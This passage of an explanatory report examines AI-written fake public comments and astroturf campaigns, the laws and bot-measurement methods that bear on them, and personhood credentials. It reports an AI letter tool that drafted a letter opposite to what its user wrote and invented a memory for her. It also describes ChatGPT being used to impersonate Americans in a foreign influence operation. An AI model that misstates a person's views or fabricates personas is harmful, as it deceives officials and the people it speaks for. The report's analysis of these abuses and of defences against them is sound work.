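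Evidence from two other campaigns makes it more plausible that messages were sent without permission. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, which had been sent through CiviClick, and the people named as senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people whose names appeared on comments against air quality rules, sent through a different platform called Speak4, told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent them. Neither case shows how common the problem was, because nobody has published a random sample from either campaign.

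In February 2026, advocates asked the state attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to look into the South Coast emails, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). Takemura reported the following month that neither had opened a formal investigation. The board had sent the rules back to a committee without setting a date to reconsider them. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that by June the district was still revising its comment process and considering a system to verify that a human had sent each submission.

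### A letter that reversed its author's opinion

A campaign can misreport a real person's views even when that person cooperates with it. Political consultants incorporated the nonprofit Neighbors for Strong Communities in Washington in June 2026. That August, it texted Californians about Paramount's planned takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, which California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 11 other state attorneys general had sued to block. The texts warned that thousands of jobs could leave the state if Bonta didn't relent.

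The group's website offered to help people write to Bonta, using software from Influent, an AI company founded by Tanner Kelly, who also co-founded the nonprofit and speaks for it. A documentary researcher who opposes the merger tried the site on 20 August and described the result in The Contrarian. The site asked her to describe a time when she or someone close to her had lost a job or struggled to make ends meet. She typed 14 words thanking Bonta for trying to block the merger. Moments later she received a draft, signed with her name and ZIP code, that urged him to drop his opposition and included a memory she had not described, of a time when finding steady work had felt impossible to her.

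She still had to send the letter herself, and Kelly points out that everyone can review a draft first. He also told her that she had knowingly entered a contrary answer to test the system, which she doesn't dispute. Her single test can't show how many other letters misstated their senders' views, but it does show that the letter's conclusion didn't depend on what the sender wrote, at least on that day. People who skim a fluent letter before approving it could easily miss an invented memory.

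In a later article in The Contrarian, she reports that Kelly admitted she had found something that "should not have happened" and said the group had strengthened its safeguards. The survey on the website had closed by then. She asked the group to check its earlier letters and tell participants to reread theirs, and found no sign that it had done so.

Kelly rejects the word "astroturf". He told The Intercept, for *This Mysterious “Astroturf” Group Popped Up to Defend the Paramount Merger*, that the campaign had hundreds of real participants, and he told the researcher in a message that it had thousands. He declined to name the group's donors, saying only that the campaign operated independently of Paramount. Warner Bros. Discovery denied paying for the texts, and Paramount didn't respond to questions. Because Walker's test for astroturf concerns hidden sponsors, the result depends heavily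 on who the unnamed donors are.

### The licence-plate cameras in Knox County

The same group had already run a campaign in Knox County, Tennessee, where residents were demanding the removal of licence-plate cameras made by Flock. *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Ashley Smith, a mother of four, received one of the group's texts in July. The group offered to draft an email to officials with AI, but she noticed that it would do so only if she said she supported the cameras. She instead wrote her own email criticising the campaign and sent it to her elected officials and a local blog.

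The campaign was a partnership between Flock and the nonprofit. The nonprofit's website says that Flock contributed technical experience and that Neighbors designed and managed the campaign independently. The text to Smith included little of this information. According to The Contrarian, the messages came from "Knox County Neighbors for Strong Communities", and residents who looked into the group found a Washington address and a California phone number.

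Helping only one side is normal in advocacy. A union doesn't draft letters for members who oppose its position, and Kelly says openly that his group takes sides. But an official who counts the letters can't see how the group filtered them. Suppose 10,000 residents answer a text and 30% of them support the cameras. If half of the supporters approve a ready-made letter, they send 1,500. If 5% of the opponents write their own, they send 350. The commissioners then receive letters that are 81% in favor, although 70% of the residents who answered are opposed, every letter is sincere, and every sender agreed to it.

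The method failed in Knox County, where the county commission voted in August to cancel the Flock contract. But the campaign faced strong opposition from residents and some of the county's leading politicians. WIVK's *Jacobs, Thompson Call for Knox County to Halt Flock Camera Deployment* (2026) reported on 27 July that the county mayor and a commissioner were publicly urging a halt. The result is therefore weak evidence about what such letters would do on an issue that few residents had heard of, where officials have the least other information.

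### Ordinary people use these tools too

A simple ban on AI in public comment would silence people with something to say. *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an analysis by the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that generative AI already helps individuals draft comments, prepare testimony and request records, and that it may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. AI might also make comments more useful to federal agencies, because a resident who can explain which clause of a rule would harm her is more likely to get a response than one who writes that she is angry.

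The Objector service in Britain illustrates both the benefit and the strain. Hannah and Paul George, a couple in Kent, built it after spending what they estimated at hundreds of hours opposing plans to turn a nearby building into a mosque. Their software scans a planning application, ranks the possible grounds for objecting by their likely impact, and writes letters and speeches. Its users presumably do object to the developments. But experts have warned that such tools could bring the planning system to a halt, since each objection takes almost no effort to write and somebody at the council still has to read it. If reading one takes ten minutes, reading a thousand would take one official more than four working weeks.

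Cabaldon told Planning Magazine that if AI makes it effortless to express an opinion, a mayor no longer knows what matters to the public. His account of what officials lose is close to the one in the signalling models.

### California's two new laws

California legislators passed two laws on the subject in 2026, and no one voted against either in the final floor votes. Both should take effect on 1 January 2027.

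The first, AB 1736, extends a rule in the state's Political Reform Act, which voters approved in 1974. The rule forbids lobbyists to create "a fictitious appearance of public favor or disfavor" for a proposed state measure, or to have messages sent to state officials in the name of an invented person or of a real one who hasn't consented. Legislators added lobbying firms in 1985. GovBuddy's *AB 1736* (2026) reproduces the new text, which adds lobbyists' employers. Previously, a company could have hired lead generators directly, as the broadband coalition did, and stayed outside the rule as long as no lobbyist took part. A violation is a misdemeanour.

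The law closes that gap but leaves larger ones. According to the California Assembly Committee on Elections' analysis, *AB 1736 (Pellerin)* (2026), the Political Reform Act's lobbying rules cover state bills and state regulations, but not city, county or other local bodies. The South Coast air district probably counts as a local body, so the law would not cover the campaign that prompted much of the public concern. The state commission responsible for enforcement has brought only one case under these rules, in 2012, when a lobbying firm and a lobbyist paid a $2,000 fine over a message from a coalition that didn't exist. Nakano (2026), in *Legislative Update*, a staff memo to the commission, expects the cost of the new law to be minor.

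The second law, SB 1159, concerns AI directly. It began as a declaration that AI systems, autonomous agents and robots aren't a "person" or a "member of the public" under California's laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed it. They asked how officials would decide that a comment came from an AI without clear criteria and without questioning the sender. California's open meeting law for local bodies lets people comment under an alias, and Oakland Privacy argued that accurate checks would probably violate commenters' privacy. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could ignore an inconvenient request by labeling it AI-generated. It also noted that reporters and researchers use software to send one records request to many agencies. Both groups argued that agencies could already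 deal with excessive requests.

The committee's analysis found the declaration's effect unclear because no agency treats AI as a person. The committee's amendments improved the bill. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), lets people use AI for their own dealings with government if the "volume and frequency" are reasonably consistent with a person's ordinary participation. That protects the woman who asks a chatbot to write about her bus route, but it may not protect the reporter with 400 records requests. The agency that receives the requests would presumably be the first to judge whether they meet that standard.

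The amendments also banned knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a person submitted something to a government agency. The section has no penalty of its own. It covers only forgery that involves AI, so it would not apply to contractors who paste names from a marketing list into a template unless their software met the law's definition of AI. A company accused under this section therefore has good reason to say that it used no AI, which is what CiviClick says about the South Coast emails.

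The law also lets agencies check for AI using the verification tools that another state law requires large AI companies to provide. Those tools cover audio, images and video, so they can't check a letter.

On a plain reading, the two laws would apply to some common practices as follows.

| Practice | AB 1736 | SB 1159's ban on false representation |
|---|---|---|
| A company with lobbyists has letters sent to state legislators in people's names without consent | Covered | Only if AI was used |
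| The same letters go to a county commission | Not covered | Only if AI was used |
| A real supporter approves an AI-written letter without knowing who paid for it | Doubtful | Not covered |
| An AI tool writes the opposite of what a person said, and she sends it unread | Doubtful | Doubtful |

California's older Bot Act, from 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity, but only when the aim is to sell something or influence a vote in an election. It doesn't fill the gaps when a campaign targets an air board's vote, which isn't an election.

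### Federal dockets

Federal agencies have had advice on handling such comments since 2021 but little new law. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, distinguished that year between mass comments, computer-generated comments and falsely attributed ones. It suggested that agencies use software to group identical comments so that staff can read one copy of each. It also recommended that people who find their names on comments they didn't write should be able to ask the agency to remove or anonymise those comments.

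These measures are sensible but limited. Grouping identical text saves time against a campaign like the one in 2017, but not against 8.5 million different letters. Letting people disown a comment works only if they discover it, and few people search rulemaking dockets for their own names. An agency could shift that work from the victim to itself by automatically sending a confirmation to each commenter's address. As the South Coast replies show, it would then have to decide how to treat people who don't reply. AI-text detectors wouldn't help much either, for the reasons given earlier.

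In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Comment Integrity and Management Act, but it didn't become law. The bill would have required agencies to check that a human had submitted each electronic comment. That check would have caught a program that files comments by itself, but not a contractor's employee who types in a stranger's name.

Federal law also does little about sponsors. A group that gets real people to sign its letters to a federal agency doesn't have to report what it spent recruiting them, because Congress dropped a disclosure rule in 1995.

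## What happens when a real movement is called fake, or is joined by fakes?

Officials who learn that a campaign contains fakes may discount all of it, including the people who meant what they wrote. American opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, is a good case for studying that mistake because it is widespread, a Chinese operation tried to join it, and some politicians and investors blame it on foreign influence.

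### The "Data Center Bandwagon" operation

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese asking for English comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. They requested short posts and cartoons that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. One prompt drew on a regional newspaper's reporting about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. Accounts on X posted the results with hashtags such as #capacityauction and links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients.

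The same operators tried a subtler method on another subject. They posed as Chinese immigrants in America, including students, mothers and clerks, and had ChatGPT write messages encouraging a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living in the United States, to talk about the failures of American policy. If this had worked, a real person would have voiced a real opinion to please an audience that didn't exist, and no check on the speaker would have found anything wrong.

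OpenAI found no evidence that the data-centre campaign achieved "meaningful breakout" beyond its own activity. The company has a large stake in the subject, since its models run in data centres, and Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* mentions OpenAI's backing for a $500 billion data centre in Ohio. That stake is a reason to ask why OpenAI publicised such a small operation. But it also makes the finding about reach more believable, because a company that wanted to discredit opposition to data centres would have gained more by reporting that the campaign had succeeded.

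X made a similar announcement on 27 August, saying it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. X's owner, Elon Musk, also has AI businesses that depend on data centres. X named no accounts and gave no figures for reach, so Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, looked for the posts himself. According to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, he searched an archive of suspended accounts for the #capacityauction hashtag, which appeared in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement, and said that "no real humans saw these posts about data centers."

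Linvill's search would have missed any of the 200 accounts that didn't use the hashtag, so his count is a minimum. X's announcement had 3.2 million views, and as with the Kirkland Lake bots, far more people heard about the fakes than saw them.

### How broad the real opposition is

The best evidence that opposition to data centres is growing comes from two surveys that asked the same question a few months apart. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) reports that 61% of 1,320 American adults opposed new data centres in their area in June and July, up from 49% in February and March, while support fell from 21% to 14%. Majorities of Democrats (69%), Republicans (54%) and independents (53%) were opposed. People who used AI often were about as opposed as people who never used it, so hostility to AI doesn't fully explain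 the opposition.

Other pollsters got somewhat different levels, partly because they asked different questions. Gallup's May poll asked specifically about AI data centres and found seven in ten respondents opposed, with 48% of all respondents strongly opposed (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Rasmussen Reports' figure for late November was 57% (*57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*).

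The opposition also appears offline. TNW counted protests in 42 states by July and more than 500 moratoriums on construction by August. New York, with a Democratic governor, and Texas, with a Republican one, both paused permits for large data centres. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* that 90% of public comments at hundreds of local government meetings were negative. People who speak at meetings usually feel more strongly than those who stay at home, but the gap here is modest, since 81% of the Annenberg survey respondents who took a side were opposed.

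### Foreign influence as an explanation

The theory that China was behind the opposition was popular before OpenAI published anything. In May Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, told an industry audience, "It's not organic and local, some of this is foreign-sourced dark money." Guests on All-In, a podcast run by wealthy technology investors, made similar claims. NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found that many of the people promoting the theory had investments in AI.

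Kevin O'Leary, a television personality, was an investor in Stratos, a planned data centre in Utah that was to cover about twice the area of Manhattan. He said his staff had examined internet addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government. He named a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and a political consultancy, Elevate Strategies, along with current and former staff. Both organisations denied the accusation. The nonprofit said O'Leary had claimed it was receiving millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party, but its tax documents showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. O'Leary didn't answer NPR's questions. He later cut the project to a quarter of its planned size after the president of the state senate raised concerns.

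The theory's main documentary support was a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates for the cryptocurrency industry. The report alleged that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American left-wing groups were working together against data centres, but accepted that citizens had legitimate concerns about water, energy costs and the grid. Specialists interviewed for WIRED's *China Didn’t Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026) were sceptical. Graham Webster of Stanford pointed out that China's English-language newspapers routinely pick up stories already running in American media, so their coverage of the protests isn't a sign of a covert campaign.

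In early June the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns against data centres. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that the committee's letter cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone. That figure measures how effective the opposition was but doesn't identify the opponents.

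After X's announcement, people began attaching a number to the theory, and it grew as they repeated it. Chris Stewart, a former member of the House Intelligence Committee, told Deseret News (2026), "It's not just 200; it's probably 200,000," although X had linked only one in a thousand of the accounts it found to the subject. Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania wrote that China wanted America "divided, afraid to build, and dependent". Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had frozen construction there, accepted that China was trying to influence the debate but said he had acted after listening to constituents.

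Chinese operators ran fake accounts that criticised data centres, but that isn't evidence that American activists receive Chinese money. That claim depends on evidence from bank transfers and tax filings, and the accusers have produced very little. Linvill told NPR that he couldn't rule out quiet payments to influencers, but saw no need for them when so many real people were already critical of data centres.

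### Take the fakes away and see what is left

Russian operators had entered a real American movement a decade earlier. The Internet Research Agency posed as Black Lives Matter activists as well as Trump supporters. In 2017 its Facebook page Blacktivist had about 360,000 likes, more than the movement's own verified page. But American activists had started using the #BlackLivesMatter hashtag in July 2013, before the agency began its American project, which the 2018 indictment dates to April 2014. DiResta, who used to study such operations at Stanford, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that Russia didn't create the conflict over race and policing that its trolls exploited. She adds that some people on the left later made the mistake of using "Russian bots" to dismiss genuine opponents.

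A reasonable test for a mixed crowd is to remove the fake accounts and ask whether the movement still stands. Three questions help to answer it:

- Were real people making the same demand before the fakes arrived?
- How much of the activity, and of the attention it received, was fake?
- Did anything happen offline that the fakes didn't organise?

The order of events matters because an account's influence remains after the account is deleted. If a fake account starts a rumour and a thousand people repeat it, removing the account leaves a thousand sincere posts, and the movement seems to have started without it.

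Fake activity is best measured by how many real people saw it. DiResta distinguishes evidence of effort from evidence of impact, and describes six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 American midterm elections with 705,864 tweets, 84% of which received no likes. An analyst who counted tweets instead of readers would have greatly overestimated the networks' importance.

Offline events are evidence of a real movement only if they were organised independently of the suspect online accounts. In May 2016 two Facebook pages run by the Internet Research Agency called opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Real people attended both because the fake pages had invited them.

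The data-centre movement passes the test on all three questions, at least for the known operation. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, had counted 142 activist groups in 24 states by March 2025, ten months before the posts that Linvill found. Those posts linked to news coverage of an existing dispute. Nobody knows what share of all posts about data centres the campaign's 90 made up, but their share of what people read was close to zero. In a random sample of adults, 61% were opposed, as were most speakers at local meetings, which the operators had no part in organising. The test can't rule out other networks that nobody has found, or show who funds any particular group.

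If an official instead dismissed any movement that contained fakes, opponents could discredit a movement cheaply. Phone verification for an X account costs 10 cents on average, so somebody could add 200 crude accounts to a rival movement for about $20, then report them to a journalist. There is no evidence that anyone did this to the data-centre campaigners, but the rule would still be a bad one because it would let $20 outweigh 500 moratoriums.

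### Where "half of them were bots" comes from

People who want to know what share of a movement is fake often rely on a published percentage. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) describe how such percentages were usually produced. Researchers collected accounts that had posted about a subject, used a program to score how bot-like each one was, chose a cut-off and reported the share of accounts above it. Most used Botometer, a classifier trained on about 88,000 accounts that people had labelled as bots or humans.

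The cut-off largely decides the answer, and Bayes' rule shows why. A classifier that tries to make as few mistakes as possible should call an account a bot when

p × P(behaviour | bot) > (1 − p) × P(behaviour | human)

Suppose an account posts in a way that is three times as common among bots as among humans. If 50% of accounts are bots, the odds are 3 to 1 that this one is a bot. If 15% are bots, the odds are 3 × 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.5 to 1, so it is probably human. Botometer offered two scores, one based on each of these assumptions. A researcher who picks a cut-off is in effect assuming what share of accounts are bots, which is what the study set out to measure.

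Gallwitz and Kreil showed how unstable the results were by repeating a study of the Twitter followers of German political parties. Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger had estimated that 9.9% were bots during the 2017 election campaign. In 2019, using the same tool, Botometer, and the same cut-off, Gallwitz and Kreil got 51.8%. Botometer's more usual cut-off gave 67%. They then examined by hand 109 of the 270,572 flagged accounts, taken at regular intervals down the list, and found no bots. More than a fifth of the 109 had tweeted only once, including one whose owner had asked Microsoft for help with her account.

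They also checked accounts from a study of vaccine debates that had counted 197,971 bots. Of the 121 flagged accounts they could check, 116 belonged to people or organisations that showed no sign of automation, including paediatricians, a trauma surgeon and an insurance company in Tanzania. The other five used some automation, but not to spread claims against vaccines. Botometer had also flagged 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots in April 2018. A year later it flagged 0.4%, possibly because its developers had added those accounts to the training data.

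This is strong evidence against the published percentages, but weaker evidence that social bots didn't exist. The true share could be nearly 3%, or about 7,000 of the German accounts, and a sample of 109 flagged accounts could still contain none. In the vaccine study, Gallwitz and Kreil couldn't check another 11 accounts because they had been deleted, and Twitter was more likely to delete bots than real people's accounts. If all 11 were bots, they would make up 8% of the sample. A patient employee at a troll farm could also pass as an ordinary user under manual inspection. Gallwitz and Kreil said they had yet to see one credible malicious social bot, but that was before the AI-written accounts at Kirkland Lake.

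Researchers in the field share some of the concern. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023) warns that over-generalised findings and poor understanding of the methods' limits are damaging the credibility of research on online manipulation.

### The Cracker Barrel logo

Commercial firms now produce many of these percentages. On 19 August 2025 the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel unveiled a plainer logo without its old man leaning on a barrel. People on X accused the company of abandoning tradition, and within days it brought the old logo back. PeakMetrics, which sells monitoring of online conversations, later reported that bots had inflated the backlash. Cracker Barrel had hired its own consultants, and investingLive (2025) repeated their figures from the Wall Street Journal.

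| Source | What it counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeakMetrics | Posts with signs of automation, in a sample of 52,000 | First 24 hours | 44.5% |
| PeakMetrics | Calls for a boycott in the same sample | First 24 hours | 49% |
| PeakMetrics | Posts with signs of automation, among more than 2 million | 19 August to 5 September | 24% |
| Cracker Barrel's consultants | Critical activity driven by fake accounts | Days after the announcement | 32–37% |

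These figures don't contradict one another, because each is a share of something different, and an automated post isn't necessarily fake. The choice of period alone nearly halved PeakMetrics' figure. But the highest figures spread most widely. In *The Scoop*, a column for public relations staff, Carter (2025) wrote that about half of the outcry was fake.

None of the percentages can be converted into a share of bots without the tool's error rates, which PeakMetrics' summary doesn't include. The correction described earlier for AI-text detectors shows how much these rates matter. Suppose the tool catches 80% of bot posts. If it also flags 10% of human posts, a flagged share of 44.5% means about 49% of the posts came from bots. If it flags 30% of human posts, the bot share is 29%, and at 40% it is 11%. PeakMetrics also found that 70% of the boycott posts used identical phrasing, which could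 come from a botnet or from supporters copying a slogan.

Even by PeakMetrics' account, the backlash passes most of the removal test. Human-run activist and meme accounts first framed the new logo as "woke", and bots then amplified them. Removing the flagged 24% would leave about 1.5 million posts, though some presumably defended the company or just told jokes. Cracker Barrel told investors in September that restaurant visits had fallen by about 8% since the announcement. Some customers may have stayed away because of an outcry that bots had enlarged, so the drop isn't fully independent evidence. Cyabra, another monitoring firm, linked the fake profiles to a 10.5% fall in Cracker Barrel's share price, but its evidence is only that the two happened at around the same time.

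The complaint was probably real but made to look larger and more urgent than it was. The removal test handles such cases badly if it allows only "real" or "fake" as answers. Executives deciding whether to reverse a logo change needed to know how many customers were angry, which they couldn't learn from a percentage of posts.

### What platforms get wrong

When a platform removes fake accounts from a movement, it can also take down what genuine activists have organised. In July 2018 Facebook removed a page called Resisters, which it had traced to inauthentic accounts, along with the page's event listing for a protest in Washington against a white nationalist rally. Administrators of five genuine pages had joined as co-hosts and posted details of transport and meeting places, and about 2,600 people had marked themselves as interested. Local organisers objected that the protest was theirs. They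 were right by the removal test, because thousands of people still marched that August, far outnumbering the white nationalists.

Facebook had a fair reason to remove a page with false owners, and leaving the listing up would have kept them in charge of a real protest. But it could have given control of the listing to one of the genuine co-hosts instead of removing it.

Automated removal is riskier when a large movement contains few fakes, as is also true of using AI-text detectors on letters. If a movement had 200 fake accounts and a million genuine ones, a detector that caught 90% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine accounts would flag 180 fakes and 10,000 genuine accounts. The detector would probably also make more errors on some groups than others, as happened with political groups on Telegram. Opponents can also try to get a genuine activist punished by filing false complaints,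 a tactic that Chinese staff described in reports as one they used against Hui Bo.

### The liar's dividend

A politician can gain by calling true evidence fake, a benefit that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend". Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between 2020 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a video of a real scandal, such as a politician's offensive remarks about race or gender. Some then saw the politician falsely call the story misinformation or a deepfake. Others saw an apology, a plain denial or no response.

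Falsely calling the story misinformation raised support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal. In one study reported in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), the researchers' article for Brookings, 44% of people who had only read the story disagreed that they would support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also saw the false claim. The tactic worked better than apologising or staying silent, and at least as well as a plain denial. It worked on members of both parties, including the opposing one.

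The claim mostly failed against video. It didn't reduce trust in the media, and it had mixed effects on whether people believed the scandal. Some participants may therefore have accepted the claim as a reason to stay loyal without believing it.

These experiments were about scandals, and nobody in them called a protest fake. If the result also applies to grassroots movements, a politician should find it easier to dismiss 20,000 letters as written by bots than footage of residents filling a council chamber. Video may lose this advantage. The experiments ended before AI video became convincing, and Schiff and colleagues saw signs that false claims of deepfakes could work better as people become more aware of deepfakes.

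### Trust in honest groups

Exposing a real astroturf campaign also harms groups that had nothing to do with it. In *Poisoning the Well* (2023), Walker and Andrew Le tested this with a survey experiment. People who learned that an apparent citizens' group was a front had less trust in advocacy groups in general. An honest campaign can therefore lose credibility because of someone else's deception, much as the sincere group does in Lyon and Maxwell's model of secret subsidies.

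In a separate experiment, Lock and Seele gave people short descriptions of organisations that used either genuine grassroots lobbying or astroturfing. Participants saw the astroturfing organisation as barely trustworthy or authentic, and rated it lower still if they thought astroturfing was common. Exaggerated claims about bots could lead people to believe it is common. The experiment only measured this belief, so it can't show that changing the belief would change people's trust.

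Neither experiment tested false accusations, but these probably do some of the same damage, since a reader who hears that a group is a foreign front usually can't check. Alliance for a Better Utah could point to tax filings that showed a decade of small, steady revenue, and it responded with a fundraising video that mocked the charge. A group of residents that formed last month to fight one building has no such record.

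## Can proof that each participant is a real person restore the signal?

A residents' group that formed last month has no decade of tax filings to show an official, but its members could prove that they are real people. If every letter and post came with proof that a different person had sent it, an operator could no longer present one opinion as the views of 20,000 people. Several such checks already exist, and they are useful to the extent that they burden a faker much more than an honest participant.

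### From an e-mail link to a credential

The table runs roughly from the weakest check to the strongest.

| Check | What it shows | Cost to an honest person | Cost to a faker |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail link | Somebody reads mail at the address | One click | Almost nothing |
| Code sent by text | Somebody can receive texts at the number | A minute, and giving out the number | About 10 cents per X account |
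| Call-back to a sample | The person named recognises the message | A few minutes, for those called | Exposure, if the names are strangers' |
| Location label | The country an account seems to operate from | Some privacy | A connection routed through another country |
| Government ID | A document exists in that name | Anonymity, and owning the document | A fake selfie, or a much harder forgery if the document has a chip |
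| Personhood credential | A real person who hasn't yet registered with this service | One enrolment, sometimes in person | Another real person for every account |

E-mail and phone checks fail because one person can hold many addresses and numbers. Anyone who owns a web domain can create thousands of addresses on it, and the SIM farms described earlier rent out numbers for one verification code at a time.

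A call-back is the only check in the table in which staff ask senders about the message itself. Suppose 10% of a campaign's letters carry the names of people who never wrote. If staff reach 50 senders picked at random, the chance that at least one denies writing is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. With five answers, the number the South Coast air district received, the chance is 41%. Staff also need to find the phone numbers themselves, because an operator who supplies the numbers can have a voice model answer the calls.

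In November 2025, X began showing the country or region where an account is based. Users soon found popular accounts that posed as American political supporters but apparently operated from abroad. Facebook's list of page managers' countries had helped expose "Trolling Stone" in the same way. The label can be wrong about people who travel or use a VPN, which routes a connection through another place. It also doesn't expose domestic sponsors, such as the broadband companies in 2017.

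Government ID can be stronger proof, depending on how a service checks it. Many services ask for a selfie with a driving licence. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) explains that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of this kind, and that criminals can buy photographs of real people holding their passports. Many passports contain a chip with cryptographically signed data, which AI can't forge. But either kind of check tells the service exactly who is speaking, which it doesn't need to know to count people.

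### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is a digital token that proves its holder is a real, unique person without revealing which person. The idea builds on research into anonymous credentials that began in the 1980s. Adler and colleagues base their version on two things AI systems can't do: pass as a person offline and break modern cryptography. Several of these researchers worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company behind World ID, the best-known such system. They write that their paper doesn't endorse World ID or any other system.

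A credential could work as follows:

1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government or a nonprofit. The issuer checks that she is real and hasn't enrolled before, using an identity document, a body measurement such as an iris scan, or people who vouch for her.
2. Her phone creates two linked numbers, a private key that never leaves the phone and a public key that goes on the issuer's list. The issuer records that her document has been used, but not which public key is hers.
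3. When she joins a website, her phone proves that it holds a private key matching some public key on the list, without showing which one. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
4. Her phone also combines the private key with the website's own identifier to produce a pseudonym. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on one website and a different one on every other.
5. The website allows one account per pseudonym, or whatever small number it chooses.

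A toy version shows how the website can block duplicates without learning names. Give each website a public number, its base, and let the pseudonym be

base^(private key) mod 23

where "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23. A public comment site has base 5 and a forum has base 7. Ana's private key is 6 and Ben's is 15.

| Person | Pseudonym on the comment site | Pseudonym on the forum |
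|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5⁶ mod 23 = 8 | 7⁶ mod 23 = 4 |
| Ben | 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19 | 7¹⁵ mod 23 = 14 |

If Ana tries to open a second account on the comment site, her phone produces 8 again, and the site refuses. She can't invent another number, because the zero-knowledge proof also shows that the number was calculated correctly. To ban her, the site only has to keep 8 on a blocklist. The site's operators can tell that 8 and 19 belong to different people but not who those people are, and none of the site's pseudonyms appear on the forum's list. With numbers this small, the site could try all 22 possible keys. Real systems use keys far too large for that, and more careful formulas.

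The limit applies separately to each issuer, so one person may have three accounts on a website that accepts three issuers. A sponsor who wanted 20,000 accounts there would still need at least 6,667 real people. Adler and colleagues accept this looser limit because a single issuer would have too much power over who can take part. They also want credentials to expire or require regular renewal, so that a stolen one doesn't work forever.

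### World ID and the European wallet

World ID comes from Altman's company Tools for Humanity, whose device, the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises. According to Eightco (2026), an investor in the project, the World Foundation reported in July 2026 that more than 39 million people had joined and that Orbs had verified more than 18 million of them. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* gave 26.1 million IDs and 12.35 million verified people in April 2025, so the verified share was just under half on both dates.

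Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that World had about 1.1 million users in North America. Even if all of them lived in the United States, they would be about 0.3% of its population, so a legislator who accepted only letters backed by a World ID would ignore nearly every constituent. World's app is now available in more than 150 countries, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* notes that users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human. The uses that Axios lists include dating profiles, concert tickets and the approval of AI agents' actions, but not writing to an official.

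The European Union's digital identity wallet could reach far more people. It is a phone app for storing official documents such as identity cards and driving licences. Under a regulation that took effect in May 2024, every member state must offer one by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 had done so. A Latvian official said on 2 December that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The European Commission was still developing the certification requirements, which may explain why he didn't count the three existing wallets.

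Governments will offer the wallet as an option. According to *eIDAS 2.0 · European Digital Identity*, an unofficial guide to the law, very large online platforms will probably have to accept it from about December 2027 wherever they require strong user authentication, which they usually don't for ordinary posting. A wallet that passes on its holder's name is only a better government ID check. To work as a personhood credential, it would have to prove "one person, not yet registered here" and nothing else. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups think the privacy safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

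### Dissidents, people without papers and rented credentials

A long-standing objection to identity checks is that some people can speak safely only if they are anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues warn that real-name rules may deter bots but endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, and they suggest letting verified people post anonymously. Personhood credentials are meant to allow this. Even if a website and the credential's issuer pooled their records, they couldn't tell from the credential who had posted what.

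This reply is right about the cryptography but has two gaps. Anyone who obtains a private key can recompute all its pseudonyms. Police who seized Ana's phone and learned that her key was 6 could work out that she was 8 on the comment site and 4 on the forum. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to its critics or ban the hardware that issues them, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge. They add that readers might discount anyone who lacks a credential, so people could need one to be believed even if the law made it optional.

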